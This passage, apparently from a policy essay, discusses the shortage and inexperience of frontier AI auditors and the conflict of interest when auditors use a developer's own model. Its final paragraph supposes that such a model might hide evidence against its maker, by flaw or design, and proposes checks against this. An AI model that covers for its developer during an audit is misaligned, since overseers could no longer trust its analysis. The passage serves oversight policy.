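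Public inspection would draw on the same small group of experts. Stein and colleagues think a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. If governments hired them from today's independent evaluators, few would be left to work for anyone else. The standards board would need experts too, because people who can't audit a frontier model would struggle to tell whether someone else had audited it well.

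Rapid growth also lowers auditors' average experience. If the number of frontier auditors doubled in a year and nobody left, half of them would have less than a year in the job. A board could require an experienced auditor to lead every team, but that would limit how many audits could run at once. It would make sense to start with the most dangerous models and add others as more auditors qualified to lead.

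AI can do some of the audit work, as METR found when it used Anthropic's models to analyse data for its assessment. But an auditor who uses a developer's model to audit that developer has a conflict of interest that older independence rules were not written to address. The model might miss evidence against its maker, through a flaw in its training or by design. A standard could require auditors to repeat a sample of the analysis by hand or with a competitor's model, and to disclose which models they used.
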